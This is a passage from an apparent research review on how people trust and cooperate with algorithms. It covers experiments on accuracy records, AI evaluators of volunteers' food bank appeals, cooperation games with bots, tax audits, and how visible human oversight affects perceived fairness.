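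Later experiments suggest that neither result holds generally. *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) lists two later studies in which people lost faith in an algorithm's advice faster than in a human's after errors, and six in which people relied on an algorithm more as they saw it make accurate predictions. The all-or-nothing choice in the 2015 studies may have contributed to the aversion, since Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people relied on a model more when they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

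### Stated and experienced accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) compared how people respond to a stated accuracy figure and to the performance they see for themselves. In the first experiment, 1,994 participants predicted whether people on 40 real speed dates had wanted to meet again. After each prediction, they saw a model's answer and could switch to it. Some had read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, while others had received no figure. The model's answers were the same for everyone. Halfway through, participants learned their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

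Before this feedback, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than other participants did. A figure of 60% or 70% had about the same effect as no figure. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people who first disagreed with the model switched to its answer. After the feedback, it explained only 1.4%. Offering 10 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

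A score of 80% hardly contradicted a stated accuracy of 90%, since a model that is truly 90% accurate would get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time. Yin and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with larger conflicts between stated and observed accuracy. When the model scored only 55% in the first half, people who had read 60% and people who had read 90% no longer differed significantly in how often they followed it. When it scored 100%, those who had read 90% still followed it more often.

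The first of these reactions makes sense, because a model with 90% accuracy would score 11 or fewer out of 20 less than once in 10,000 tries. But a model with 60% accuracy would get all 20 right only about once in 27,000 tries, so a perfect score should have discredited the 60% figure just as thoroughly. A third experiment, with stated figures of 50% and 90%, found that the claim still mattered after a score of 55%, so the second experiment may have missed a small effect. These results therefore don't establish that people drop a flattering claim more readily than an unflattering one.

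In the third experiment, the model's observed score also affected how often people followed it, whichever accuracy figure they had read. In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues found signs that people compared the model's score with their own. They tended to trust the model more if it had outscored them, except when its score was far below the stated figure. This suggests that an inflated accuracy claim can reduce trust in a model even among users who would do worse without it.

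People can also learn an algorithm's record from feedback after each decision. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, used the same kind of speed-dating predictions in two experiments with a total of 1,511 people. Some participants learned after each prediction whether the couple had wanted a second date. Others received a chart of the factors behind the model's predictions, and some received both or neither. Feedback increased the weight people gave the model's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts had a smaller effect that wasn't reliable. Neither feedback nor charts improved people's final predictions much, even though the model was more accurate than they were on average.

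### Comparing the algorithm with oneself

Whether people should rely on an algorithm that is right 70% of the time depends on how accurate they would be without it. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) designed the experiments in *Adapting to the algorithm* around this comparison. Students judged whether breast scans showed cancer or which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from an algorithm that they knew was right 70% of the time. Practice and feedback showed them how well they did without it. On their own, they typically got about 95% of the easy items right and about 52% of the hard ones, barely better than guessing.

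With equal numbers of easy and hard items, a student who always followed the algorithm would score 70%, and one who always ignored it would score about 73.5%. A student who used it only for the hard items would score 82.5%. Participants came to largely ignore the algorithm on easy items and rely on it for hard ones. The same person could therefore look averse to algorithms or appreciative of them, depending on which items a researcher chose.

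People sometimes misjudge whether they can do better than an algorithm. Liang and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which participants used a simple rule to guess which students had won honours. The rule was right 70% of the time, and some participants read that people who tried to beat it usually did much worse. Most of them tried anyway and scored lower than the rule would have. Participants departed from the rule more when they got feedback, perhaps because each of its mistakes looked like a chance to do better.

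### Early and late errors

The order of successes and mistakes doesn't affect the clerk's calculation, which gives 75% whether the seven correct decisions come before or after the three wrong ones. In practice, an early run of errors can reduce reliance more than a later one. Gill and colleagues had participants play rock-paper-scissors in sets of 50 rounds. In each round, a player made a provisional choice, saw an algorithm's recommendation, and then switched or stayed. The algorithm looked for patterns in the opponent's play, since people rarely choose at random.

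Players relied on the algorithm less after early errors and more after early successes. Those who had accepted its advice reacted to how the round turned out, but those who had rejected it tended to reject it again. They did so even though all players could see after each round what the other choice would have earned, and so could tell when they had rejected good advice. The algorithm learned as it went, so its early errors should arguably have counted for less than its later ones.

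None of these experiments compared every way of conveying a record on a single scale. In Yin and colleagues' work, a stated accuracy figure mattered most when people had no other information, and its influence shrank once they had seen the model perform. The accuracy people experience, judged against their own score, therefore probably affects reliance most. People whose cases an algorithm decides rarely get that experience. A job applicant usually can't see whether the people an algorithm rejected would have done well, so she may have only a published figure and the decision in her own case to compare it with.

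### When accuracy is not enough

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to find out when people prefer AI to humans. They proposed that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations on average when both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 otherwise. An MIT article about the research, *How we really judge AI* (2025), gives examples of tasks where people tend to favour AI, such as fraud detection, and where they don't, such as job interviews and therapy.

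In one analysis in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, people preferred humans by 0.36 standard deviations when AI seemed capable but they wanted someone to consider their individual circumstances. An applicant might therefore be convinced by an algorithm's good record that it is usually right and still want a human to read her application.

However, the meta-analysis can't show the effect of a track record. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context. The researchers therefore compared tasks that differ in much more than how capable AI seems, such as sorting data and giving therapy. Appreciation was also weaker when studies measured behaviour instead of attitudes, and the studies date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

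Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), found a smaller average preference for humans among consumers, 0.21 standard deviations across 440 results. They argue that this preference is changing rapidly and is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

More recent experiments show that information about accuracy can change beliefs without changing reliance. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI recommended one of two answers, and some participants received information about its accuracy. The AI was right 73% of the time when it recommended "Over 21". Participants with the information later estimated this figure at 71% on average, and those without it at 65%. The two groups' estimates for the other answer, and for the AI's overall accuracy, did not differ significantly. The information also did not meaningfully change how far people moved toward the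 AI's recommendations. This fits the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues observed, since a six-point change in belief is unlikely to produce a visible change in behaviour.

People still reject a lot of good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public failed to follow correct algorithmic advice about identifying aeroplanes in 45.1% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 44.4%. The paper calls this algorithm aversion, but the measure also counts people who would have ignored the same advice from a human.

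An accuracy record is harder to interpret for current AI systems because one assistant does many jobs. Biswas and colleagues set their simulated assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants carried their opinions of it from one task to the next. For every 10 points more accurate they thought the assistant was at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. An organisation that advertises a chatbot's success at one job may therefore raise expectations of it at another, even if it does that job poorly.

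### Good advice and self-interest

Participants in nearly all of these experiments relied on an algorithm for their own benefit, so greater reliance isn't evidence of generosity. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people who refused good advice reduced only their own earnings.

Cooperation can also change a great deal when people learn nothing about a machine's accuracy. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. They cooperated in 49% of rounds when they couldn't communicate with it and in 84% when they could chat with it before each series of rounds. Unlike a record of correct forecasts, the chat gave them a chance to agree on a plan.

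## Whether a good record makes people more cooperative

An algorithm's accuracy makes people more cooperative only if it changes what they will do for others or for the organisation that runs the algorithm, not just whether they follow its advice. This could happen in at least two ways, which differ most in how they would affect people who have nothing to gain.

### Two routes from accuracy to cooperation

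In the instrumental route, people work hard or report honestly because it pays, and it pays only if whoever judges them can recognise it. Suppose a system sorts food bank appeals into good and bad ones, gets each appeal right with probability *q*, and awards a bonus *B* to those it rates as good. A volunteer who works hard and writes a good appeal receives the bonus with probability *q*. If she dashes off a bad one, she receives it only when the system makes a mistake, with probability 1 − *q*. Working hard is therefore worth

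*qB* − (1 − *q*)*B* = (2*q* − 1)*B*

With a bonus of $10, hard work is worth $8 if the system is right 90% of the time, $2 if it is right 60% of the time, and nothing if it is no better than chance. The same formula applies to a fine on people the system classifies as dishonest, and to bonuses and fines decided by a human judge.

In the legitimacy route, people cooperate with an authority because they feel it deserves their cooperation. *When the agency wants too much* (Lancee, Rossel and Kasper, 2023) reviews research suggesting that taxpayers comply more when a tax agency treats them with respect, lets them express their views and applies its rules consistently. An agency that keeps getting people's incomes wrong will struggle to seem fair, but accuracy is only part of legitimacy, since an accurate agency can still be rude or refuse to listen.

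If there is no bonus, *B* is zero, and the instrumental route predicts that a good record will make no difference. The legitimacy route predicts that it will still make a difference, even to behavior the system never evaluates, such as donating or helping another volunteer.

The volunteer may, however, want her appeal to raise money for the families who use the food bank. If the food bank sends out only the appeals that the system rates highly, *B* can stand for the good her appeal would do. She then has an instrumental reason to care about the system's accuracy, even though she gains nothing herself, and the volunteers who care most about the families should react most strongly to an inaccurate system.

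### Volunteers who expected a poor judge

In the food bank experiment by Abel and colleagues, the volunteers who cared most seem to have reacted least. The researchers recruited 2,280 Americans online in the summer of 2025 and asked whether they would spend a few minutes on a prosocial task for an unnamed cause. The 1,491 who agreed watched a short video about food shortages and wrote a message asking people to donate to a local food bank.

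Volunteers were randomly told that either a group of people or an AI algorithm would rate their message. Some were also randomly chosen to receive performance pay of one cent per rating point, up to $1, plus $10 for writing one of the 20 highest-rated messages. The AI was GPT-4, which used the same scoring instructions as the human raters.

The researchers measured effort mainly by writing time, which they recorded without telling the volunteers. Those who expected human raters and no pay wrote for 294 seconds on average. To measure commitment to the cause, the researchers had asked beforehand how far the US government should prioritise food shortages over other social problems, on a scale from 0 to 100. They split the volunteers at the median answer of 80. Volunteers above the median later donated 27% more of their bonus to the food bank, so the question seems to measure commitment.

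The table gives the change in writing time when volunteers expected the AI instead of people, after adjustment for demographic differences.

| Volunteers | No pay | Performance pay |
|---|---|---|
| All | −7 seconds | −24 seconds |
| Less committed | −36 seconds | −40 seconds |
| More committed | +22 seconds | −10 seconds |

AI evaluation reduced writing time by 12% to 14% among less committed participants. In the unpaid group, human readers also rated these participants' messages 3.5 points lower out of 100, and the participants spent 16% less time on the optional task of writing hashtags for the campaign. Abel and colleagues detected no effect on writing time or quality among committed volunteers.

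The contrast between the two groups is clearer among unpaid volunteers than paid ones. Abel and colleagues describe it as statistically significant with and without pay, but the significant figure in their table for paid volunteers compares them with unpaid volunteers who had human raters. Among paid volunteers alone, the effect of AI evaluation differs between the two groups by about 30 seconds, with a margin of error of about 50 seconds based on the published figures.

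Neither version of the instrumental explanation fits these results well. If volunteers wrote less because they thought the AI would fail to reward good work, performance pay should have made the drop larger, but among less committed volunteers it was nearly the same with and without pay. If volunteers worried that the AI would overlook the messages most useful to the food bank, the committed ones should have reacted most, but they didn't. They rated the AI as poorly as the others did, but may have written as well as they could no matter who was judging.

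Volunteers rated how well the process would identify the most effective messages, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the unpaid groups, human raters averaged 7.9 and the AI scored about 1.1 points lower. Volunteers also considered the AI less fair and less transparent. Before any demographic adjustment, less committed volunteers wrote for about 41 fewer seconds with the AI than with human raters. Adjusting for perceived effectiveness reduces this gap by about 10 seconds, so perceived effectiveness accounts for about a quarter of it. Perceived fairness and transparency account for less.

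That quarter is estimated from a correlation, because Abel and colleagues measured how accurate volunteers thought the AI was but did not manipulate it. They also did not tell volunteers how well the AI or the human raters had picked messages in the past. Volunteers who doubted the AI may have differed in other ways from those who didn't, which is a common weakness of this kind of mediation analysis.

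Other comparisons also give some reason for doubt. Frequent AI users and people with a favourable view of technology rated the AI as more effective than other volunteers did, but neither group put in more effort in response to it. In the unpaid groups, AI evaluation reduced writing time by 48 seconds more among people who viewed technology favourably than among the rest. These traits were not randomly assigned either, but if believing the AI was accurate were enough to restore effort, a smaller reduction among people who viewed technology favourably would be more likely.

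### Better criteria and a week's feedback

Abel and colleagues also tested whether volunteers objected to the criteria they thought the AI used. The researchers truthfully told half of the unpaid volunteers with an AI evaluator that it would assess how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable their message was. This made them about 20 percentage points more likely than the other half to expect emotional language and anecdotes to earn a good rating. But they didn't consider the AI significantly more effective or fairer, and they didn't write for longer.

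This null result is sometimes relevant to proposals for making algorithms seem more human, but it provides little evidence about the effect of track records. A volunteer can believe that an AI looks for emotional impact in messages and still doubt that it can recognise that impact. Evidence that the messages the AI preferred had raised more money would address that doubt directly, but nobody in the experiment received any.

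About a week later, 1,331 volunteers returned and learned whether their message had scored above or below the median, and whether it was one of the 20 chosen for possible use. They could then write a campaign slogan for no pay. Among volunteers who had not received performance pay, those who got bad news from the AI spent about 13 seconds (20%) less on the slogan than those who got bad news from human raters. Abel and colleagues call this difference significant, but in their table it narrowly misses even the lenient 10% threshold. They found no significant difference after good news.

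People rated the AI as less effective and less fair than human raters, even when its feedback on their message was positive. The gap in perceived effectiveness may have narrowed, from 1.1 points before feedback to 0.6 after. The feedback told volunteers how the AI had rated their message but not whether that rating was accurate, so it was not a track record. People who got good news also rated the process as more effective than people who got bad news did, by 1.5 points among unpaid volunteers with human raters. People may therefore perceive a rater as more accurate partly because they are pleased with the result.

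Donations offer a rough test of the legitimacy route, since the evaluator doesn't judge them. Volunteers with an AI evaluator gave 4.5% to 6% less of their bonus to the food bank, but the difference was not statistically significant. Abel and colleagues also asked the people who rated the messages whether they would donate to an organisation that used AI to pick effective ones. About 30% said they would be less likely to donate, and 3% more likely. Of those less likely to donate, 40% said using AI seemed inauthentic, while 10% doubted that it could identify effective messages. A good track record would address only the doubts about effectiveness.

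### A computer that fines the wrong people

Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2017), in *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error*, varied the accuracy of an automated authority. Students in Hangzhou, China, played a public goods game in groups of five. In each round, every player had 20 points and put either all or none of them into a common pot. Each player then received 0.4 points for every point in the pot, so a player who contributed 20 points got back 8 of them, a loss of 12.

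The groups tried two ways of dealing with free riders. In peer punishment, players saw the others' contributions without names and could spend points to reduce someone's earnings by four times the amount spent. Under the computerised authority, each player paid a fee of 3 points per round, and the computer automatically fined every apparent free rider 16 points. After four rounds with each system, the groups voted four times, each time choosing the system for the next four rounds.

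In some treatments, each report had a 10% chance of showing a contributor as a free rider or a free rider as a contributor. These errors affected peers, the computer or both. Players knew the error rate and learned after each round how many errors there had been. The contributions in the table come from the rounds before the first vote, when every group had to use the computer.

| Who received unreliable reports | Average contribution under the computer, out of 20 | Groups that voted for the computer |
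|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.9 | About 50% |
| Peers only | 19.3 | Over 90% |
| The computer only | 16.8 | About 30% |
| Both | 16.6 | About 70% |

Players contributed significantly more under the accurate computer (about 19 points) than under the error-prone one (about 17 points), in the statistical sense. Unlike the food bank result, this difference is causal evidence that people cooperate more under an automated judge when it makes fewer mistakes.

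Standard economic theory predicts no difference, because contributing was the more profitable choice in both cases. With perfect reports, a player who contributed lost 12 points and avoided a fine of 16, so she came out 4 points ahead. With errors, avoiding the fine was worth (2 × 0.9 − 1) × 16 = 12.8 points by the earlier formula, so she came out only 0.8 points ahead.

The result therefore fits the instrumental route, at least for people who calculate roughly. Markussen and colleagues suggest that some players found the best strategy hard to work out and learned it gradually. Where only the computer made errors, average contributions under it rose to 18.9 points in later rounds. But by then only groups that had voted for the computer were using it, and they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

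The votes suggest that players cared about more than their earnings. When only the computer made errors, players earned more in the trial rounds with the computer (30.1 points per round) than in those with peer punishment (27.5), yet about 70% of groups voted for peer punishment. They may have expected it to work better with practice, as it did, or disliked a system that regularly fined innocent people.

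When peers and the computer were equally unreliable, support for the computer rose from about half of the groups to 70%, although this was significant in only one of the four votes. In the published version of the study, *Algorithmic Leviathan or Individual Choice* (2023), Markussen, Putterman and Wang suggest that people are reluctant to punish someone personally on unreliable evidence, so they may prefer to leave punishment to a machine, even one that makes as many mistakes. No group could choose a human official, so the experiment doesn't show whether players wanted a machine in particular or just wanted someone else to do the punishing.

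### Audits that find too much

An authority's mistakes can also make people more honest. Lancee and colleagues tested this in an online experiment on tax audits, without an algorithm, using a representative sample of UK taxpayers. Participants decided how much of their income to declare and might be audited. In some conditions, the audit could overestimate their income, so even people who declared everything could be fined. The researchers varied how often audits overestimated income and by how much.

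Participants declared more of their income when audits were more likely to overestimate it. Standard theory can explain this if people dislike risk. An overestimate adds the same amount to the fine whatever a taxpayer has declared, so it doesn't change how much she saves by declaring another pound. But it leaves her with less money if she is audited, and a cautious person will declare more to reduce that loss. By the same reasoning, larger overestimates should also have led participants to declare more, but they didn't.

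Going through such an audit had the opposite effect. Participants whose income the audit had overestimated reduced their compliance by at least 7 percentage points in their next declaration. They declared less than both people who had not been audited and people who had been audited accurately.

Resentment at unfair treatment seems the more likely cause of this drop in honesty, which supports the legitimacy route. Other researchers have proposed two other causes for drops after an audit. One is a desire to win back the lost money, but this drop did not depend on the size of the fine. The other is a mistaken belief that another audit is unlikely to follow, but an accurate audit should have changed people's guesses about the next one just as much. People who were mostly honest throughout the experiment hardly reacted to an audit, much as Abel and colleagues' committed volunteers showed no clear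 reaction to the AI.

Knowing that an authority makes mistakes can therefore have the opposite effect on people from being the victim of one. A published error rate might frighten taxpayers into honesty, while each wrong decision makes the taxpayer it harms less willing to comply. However, Lancee and colleagues' results can't show whether people would resent a machine's mistake as much as an official's.

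### Machines with a record of cooperating

A machine's cooperative record could at least correct people's pessimism about how it will treat them. Experiments with repeated games have produced three different results.

*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 698 people each played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a single partner. The partner was either a person or a bot, and the researchers told about half of the participants truthfully which it was and misled the rest. This separates the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what people believe the partner is. The bot used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

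Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, mainly because cooperation between humans declined over time while cooperation with bots held steady. But people who thought they were playing a bot cooperated less throughout, by about 10 percentage points. This gap was not significant in the first round but became so by the second and third, whatever the partner had done so far, and 50 rounds of play did not significantly reduce it.

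Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 participants that, according to data, people do better when they treat the bot like a human. This was roughly true, since participants who cooperated more also tended to earn more. But those who received the message behaved essentially like those who did not.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found no such bias in groups. The 236 participants played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one bot, which the researchers described as either a human or an AI. Depending on the group, the bot gave all of its 100 tokens in every round, gave none, or matched the group's previous average. After each round, participants saw only the group's total contribution and their own earnings.

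Labelling a group member as an AI made almost no difference to contributions. Average contributions in the two conditions differed by 0.4 tokens, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than 5. Mutzner and colleagues had not planned this test in advance, but they had predicted that people would contribute less with an AI in the group, so they had no obvious reason to favour a null result. Participants did, however, give more after rounds in which the others, or they themselves, had given more. In a single prisoner's dilemma afterwards, they cooperated about equally often whether or not their group had supposedly included an AI.

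Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) reported a third result in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, based on three experiments with 975 people in total. A conference paper from the same team, *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, describes two experiments in detail. Both used a trust game in which the trustor, called the selector, chose between two candidate partners. In each round, the selector could keep 10 points or invest them in one of the candidates, and the investment tripled as usual. Before choosing, the selector could send each candidate a question and read the answers.

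Some candidates were people and others were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bots returned about 19 of the 30 points on average, while people returned 11 or 12. When selectors couldn't see which candidates were bots, they chose bots and people about equally often, even though the bots' messages were more than twice as long. They underestimated the bots' returns and came to overestimate people's, apparently because they attributed some of the bots' high returns to people.

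When an icon identified the bots, selectors who invested chose a person 59% of the time in the first two rounds but 42% in the last five. By the tenth and final round, they expected a bot to return 18.2 points and a person 13.4. The bots' cooperative record had therefore reversed the selectors' initial preference, although the evidence is modest for both the early preference for people and the later preference for bots (p = 0.038 for each).

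### What the record made visible and profitable

These results conflict less than they seem to, because participants could see different things and had different reasons to respond.

| Experiment | What participants saw of the machine's behaviour | What they decided | Effect of knowing or believing it was a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Every move of a single partner | Whether to cooperate with it | Less cooperation throughout |
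| Mutzner and colleagues | Only its share in a group total | How much to give the group | No detectable effect |
| Jiang and colleagues | What it and a rival candidate would return | Which partner to trust with money | Fewer choices at first, more later |

In the public goods experiment, participants couldn't see the machine's record. When the total was low, they couldn't tell whether the AI or one of the two other people had given little. Whether the bot gave everything or nothing had no significant effect on how much participants contributed. Mutzner and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that the label might matter if people could see what the AI gave.

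The two other people in the group may also have helped sustain cooperation. Each token contributed to the pot paid 0.375 tokens to each player, or 1.125 to the three humans together, so contributing benefited people even if the AI's share was worth nothing to anyone. Mutzner and colleagues contrast their result with that of Makovi and colleagues, who found a machine penalty when participants believed all their partners were machines.

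Jiang and colleagues' selectors had the best opportunity to learn. They met several bots and several people, could tell them apart, and saw what both candidates would have returned, including the one they rejected. Participants in the 2019 experiment met only one partner and had no human to compare it with. The bot's behaviour also depended on how they played. When people defected, S++ lowered its expectations and became less likely to try for mutual cooperation, and its expectations fell further when people knew it was a bot. Participants who distrusted it may therefore have seen a worse record than those who tried cooperating with it.

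The incentives also differed. A selector who learned that bots returned more could earn more by choosing one, so self-interest is enough to explain the change. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a player can also exploit a partner with a good record, at least for a round. Since the experiments differ in all these ways at once, they can't show which difference matters most.

Jiang and colleagues' experiments show how people behaved alongside more generous bots. Human candidates returned 11.4 points on average when they competed with undisclosed bots and 12.3 when they competed only with other people. They returned 12.2 points when the bots' identity was public and 11.0 when it was hidden. Neither difference was statistically significant, even though candidates who returned little were losing investments to bots by the end. The bots never had to trust a person, so the experiments don't show whether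 people would have repaid the bots' trust.

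## How visible human oversight changes acceptance and perceived fairness

People can learn from a system's accuracy record how often it is right, but not what will happen to them when it is wrong. Organisations often respond to that worry by saying that a human remains involved. How much this reassures people depends partly on whether they can overrule the system themselves. A loan officer who can overrule a credit score keeps some control over her own work, but an applicant gains no control from hearing that the officer can overrule it.

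Discussions of human oversight often cite studies of people who can overrule an algorithm, such as loan officers, as evidence about people subject to its decisions, such as loan applicants. The two are easy to confuse because "human in the loop" describes both arrangements. But a loan officer may value her veto because she trusts her own judgement or enjoys using it, and neither reason applies to the applicant.

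### Users who can adjust an algorithm

The best-known evidence on user control comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who coined the term "algorithm aversion". They looked for a way to get people to use an algorithm that they knew made mistakes. In their first study, 288 people in a university laboratory read nine facts about each of 20 real high school students and predicted each student's percentile on a maths test, earning up to $5 for accuracy. Everyone learned that a statistical model's forecasts for such students were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

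Among participants who could not change the model's forecasts, only 32% chose to use them over their own. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts. Both of these groups also made more accurate forecasts than the first, because more of them used the model.

A second study, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they couldn't change the forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% when they could move them by 10 percentiles, 71% for 5 and 68% for 2. A change of 2 percentiles does little to reduce an error of 17.5, so participants can't have valued the option mainly for correcting mistakes. They seem to have wanted some say in the result, even a very small one.

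Participants in these studies held the token control themselves, so the results don't show that a token reviewer would satisfy the public. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were more willing to use another person's forecasts when they could adjust them. The appeal of adjustment therefore isn't specific to machines, and it may have little to do with wanting a human to supervise them.

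In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2022) used the same task and model with 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. The students chose between recommendations from the model and from other people. The researchers picked human estimates that closely matched the model's and told the students that the two sources were equally accurate on average. Students preferred the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept the recommendation as it stood, and that share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust it.

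The increase is much smaller than the one Dietvorst and colleagues found, probably because the students could adjust the recommendation from either source. The option to adjust gave the algorithm no advantage over the human source, whereas in the earlier studies it removed the main drawback of choosing the model.

The students' adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, although students were more confident in their predictions when they could adjust the recommendations. In the earlier studies, allowing adjustments improved accuracy because it drew people away from their own forecasts, which were worse than the model's. In Zurich, both sources were equally good, so switching to the algorithm didn't improve accuracy, and the adjustments only reduced it. Sele and Chugunova also report that students were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and corrected large errors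 by less.

### Hearing that someone else is in charge

People subject to an algorithm's decisions usually learn about human oversight by being told of it. Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo tested the effect of such assurances in an online experiment, published in 2021 as *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"*. Participants initially trusted an AI system more when they learned that a human was in the loop. This finding is limited to initial trust because they had only the assurance to go on, with no experience of the system or its overseer.

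Research on medical care has found a similar effect. According to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, having a clinician oversee the AI made patients 18.4% more likely to choose a visit. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes research in which the public also reacted less negatively to an AI's mistakes if physicians seemed actively involved in how the hospital used it.

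Neither finding shows how much the human has to do. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) varied the amount of human involvement in public decisions. In this online study, 1,598 Americans rated the fairness of the decision procedure from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). They were not told how any case had turned out. Each participant read three scenarios. In one, the police decide whether to search everyone in a small area of a city for weapons. In another, a school board chooses among applicants. In the third, an immigration officer decides where to place refugees, based on their chances of finding work.

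Each participant saw one of four procedures, which stayed the same in all three scenarios. In the first, an official analyses the case without an algorithm. With high human involvement, an algorithm assesses the case, but the official always does a separate analysis before deciding. With low human involvement, the official usually follows the algorithm and only sometimes does a separate analysis. Under full automation, the algorithm decides and the official cannot override it.

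| Average fairness rating, from 1 to 7 | All scenarios | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Algorithm with high human involvement | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Algorithm with low human involvement | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

Across all scenarios, participants rated high involvement significantly above every other procedure, partly because they expected it to be the most accurate. They rated full automation significantly below all the others. The gap between these two procedures is a modest 0.56 points, or a little over a third of a standard deviation if ratings varied as much as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assume in their power calculations. Even full automation scored above the midpoint of the scale, so these participants mostly saw it as acceptable, though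 less fair than the alternatives.

The official has the last word in both middle procedures, but she examines every case in only one of them. That one scored 0.36 points higher, and a formal power to decide can't explain the gap. The other, in which she seldom looks for herself, scored only 0.20 points higher than full automation. That difference was significant overall, but not in the policing or refugee scenarios taken separately. It may also be exaggerated, because participants were told outright that the official had no discretion under full automation, which few agencies would say publicly.

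Under high involvement, the official repeats the whole analysis, so the algorithm saves the agency no labour, as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach acknowledge. By Baum and Laux's test, the official is a gate in both middle procedures, because nothing happens until she decides. The ratings therefore don't measure what people think of a supervisor who watches a system run and steps in on exceptions, an arrangement many busy organisations would want.

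The participants only imagined these decisions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked them whether they would want the procedure for the public and whether they would want it if it affected them personally, and the answers didn't seem to differ. But someone who imagines being refused a school place may react less strongly than someone who has been refused one. The researchers expect people to comply less with fully automated decisions, although they measured opinions rather than behavior.

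Human involvement doesn't reassure everyone, and people who distrust the overseer have little reason to welcome oversight. In the policing scenario, an officer deciding alone scored no better than the algorithm alone, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest may reflect lost trust in the police after repeated abuses. They also describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had too few Black officers. In a survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues, students considered an algorithm fairer than a human admissions committee.

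### What people may want from an overseer

An obvious reason to want a human overseer is that she might catch a mistake. If that were people's only reason, they should be just as satisfied with a second algorithm that corrected as many mistakes.

People may also want someone to consider their particular circumstances. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a qualitative study in four countries, found that people saw algorithmic decisions as less flexible and compassionate than they would like. Perceived fairness also depends on the type of decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes an American experiment by Lee in which people judged algorithms and human managers about equally fair at assigning or scheduling work. They judged algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating work, partly because they thought a machine lacked intuition and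 found being evaluated by one dehumanising. A human overseer can meet these objections only by looking at the individual case.

Some people may only need to know that someone is accountable for the system. Bran Knowles, a data scientist at Lancaster University, argues in *Research explores promoting public trust in AI* (2021) that the public can't judge whether individual AI systems deserve trust and shouldn't have to. She thinks people need to know that someone with the right skills is examining AI and can impose sanctions if it causes harm or is likely to. This kind of oversight could reassure an applicant even if nobody reads her file, whereas applicants who want individual attention need someone to read theirs.

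Finally, the person affected may want to be heard. Human oversight doesn't guarantee this, since an overseer can check a decision without speaking to them. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study that examined oversight separately from the ability to contest a decision. Being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did.

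That null result looks inconsistent with the Max Planck ratings, but "human oversight" can mean many things. The Max Planck participants barely raised their ratings when an official seldom looked at the cases, so a study that described its overseer vaguely could easily find no effect. None of the Max Planck procedures gave the affected person a chance to speak, so a wish to be heard can't explain why participants rated high involvement highest. Correction and individual attention are better explanations than accountability, because an official who examines every case offers more of both, while officials in both middle procedures are equally answerable for the decision.

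The food bank would need a different arrangement to meet each of these wishes. A volunteer who wants her appeal read needs a staff member to read it. One who thinks the score is wrong needs a way to challenge it. An annual outside audit might satisfy a volunteer who mainly wants to know that the food bank would drop a bad system. If the food bank announces that "a person oversees the scores," it doesn't clearly promise any of these things, though each volunteer may think it has promised the one she cares about.

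### Reassurance without protection

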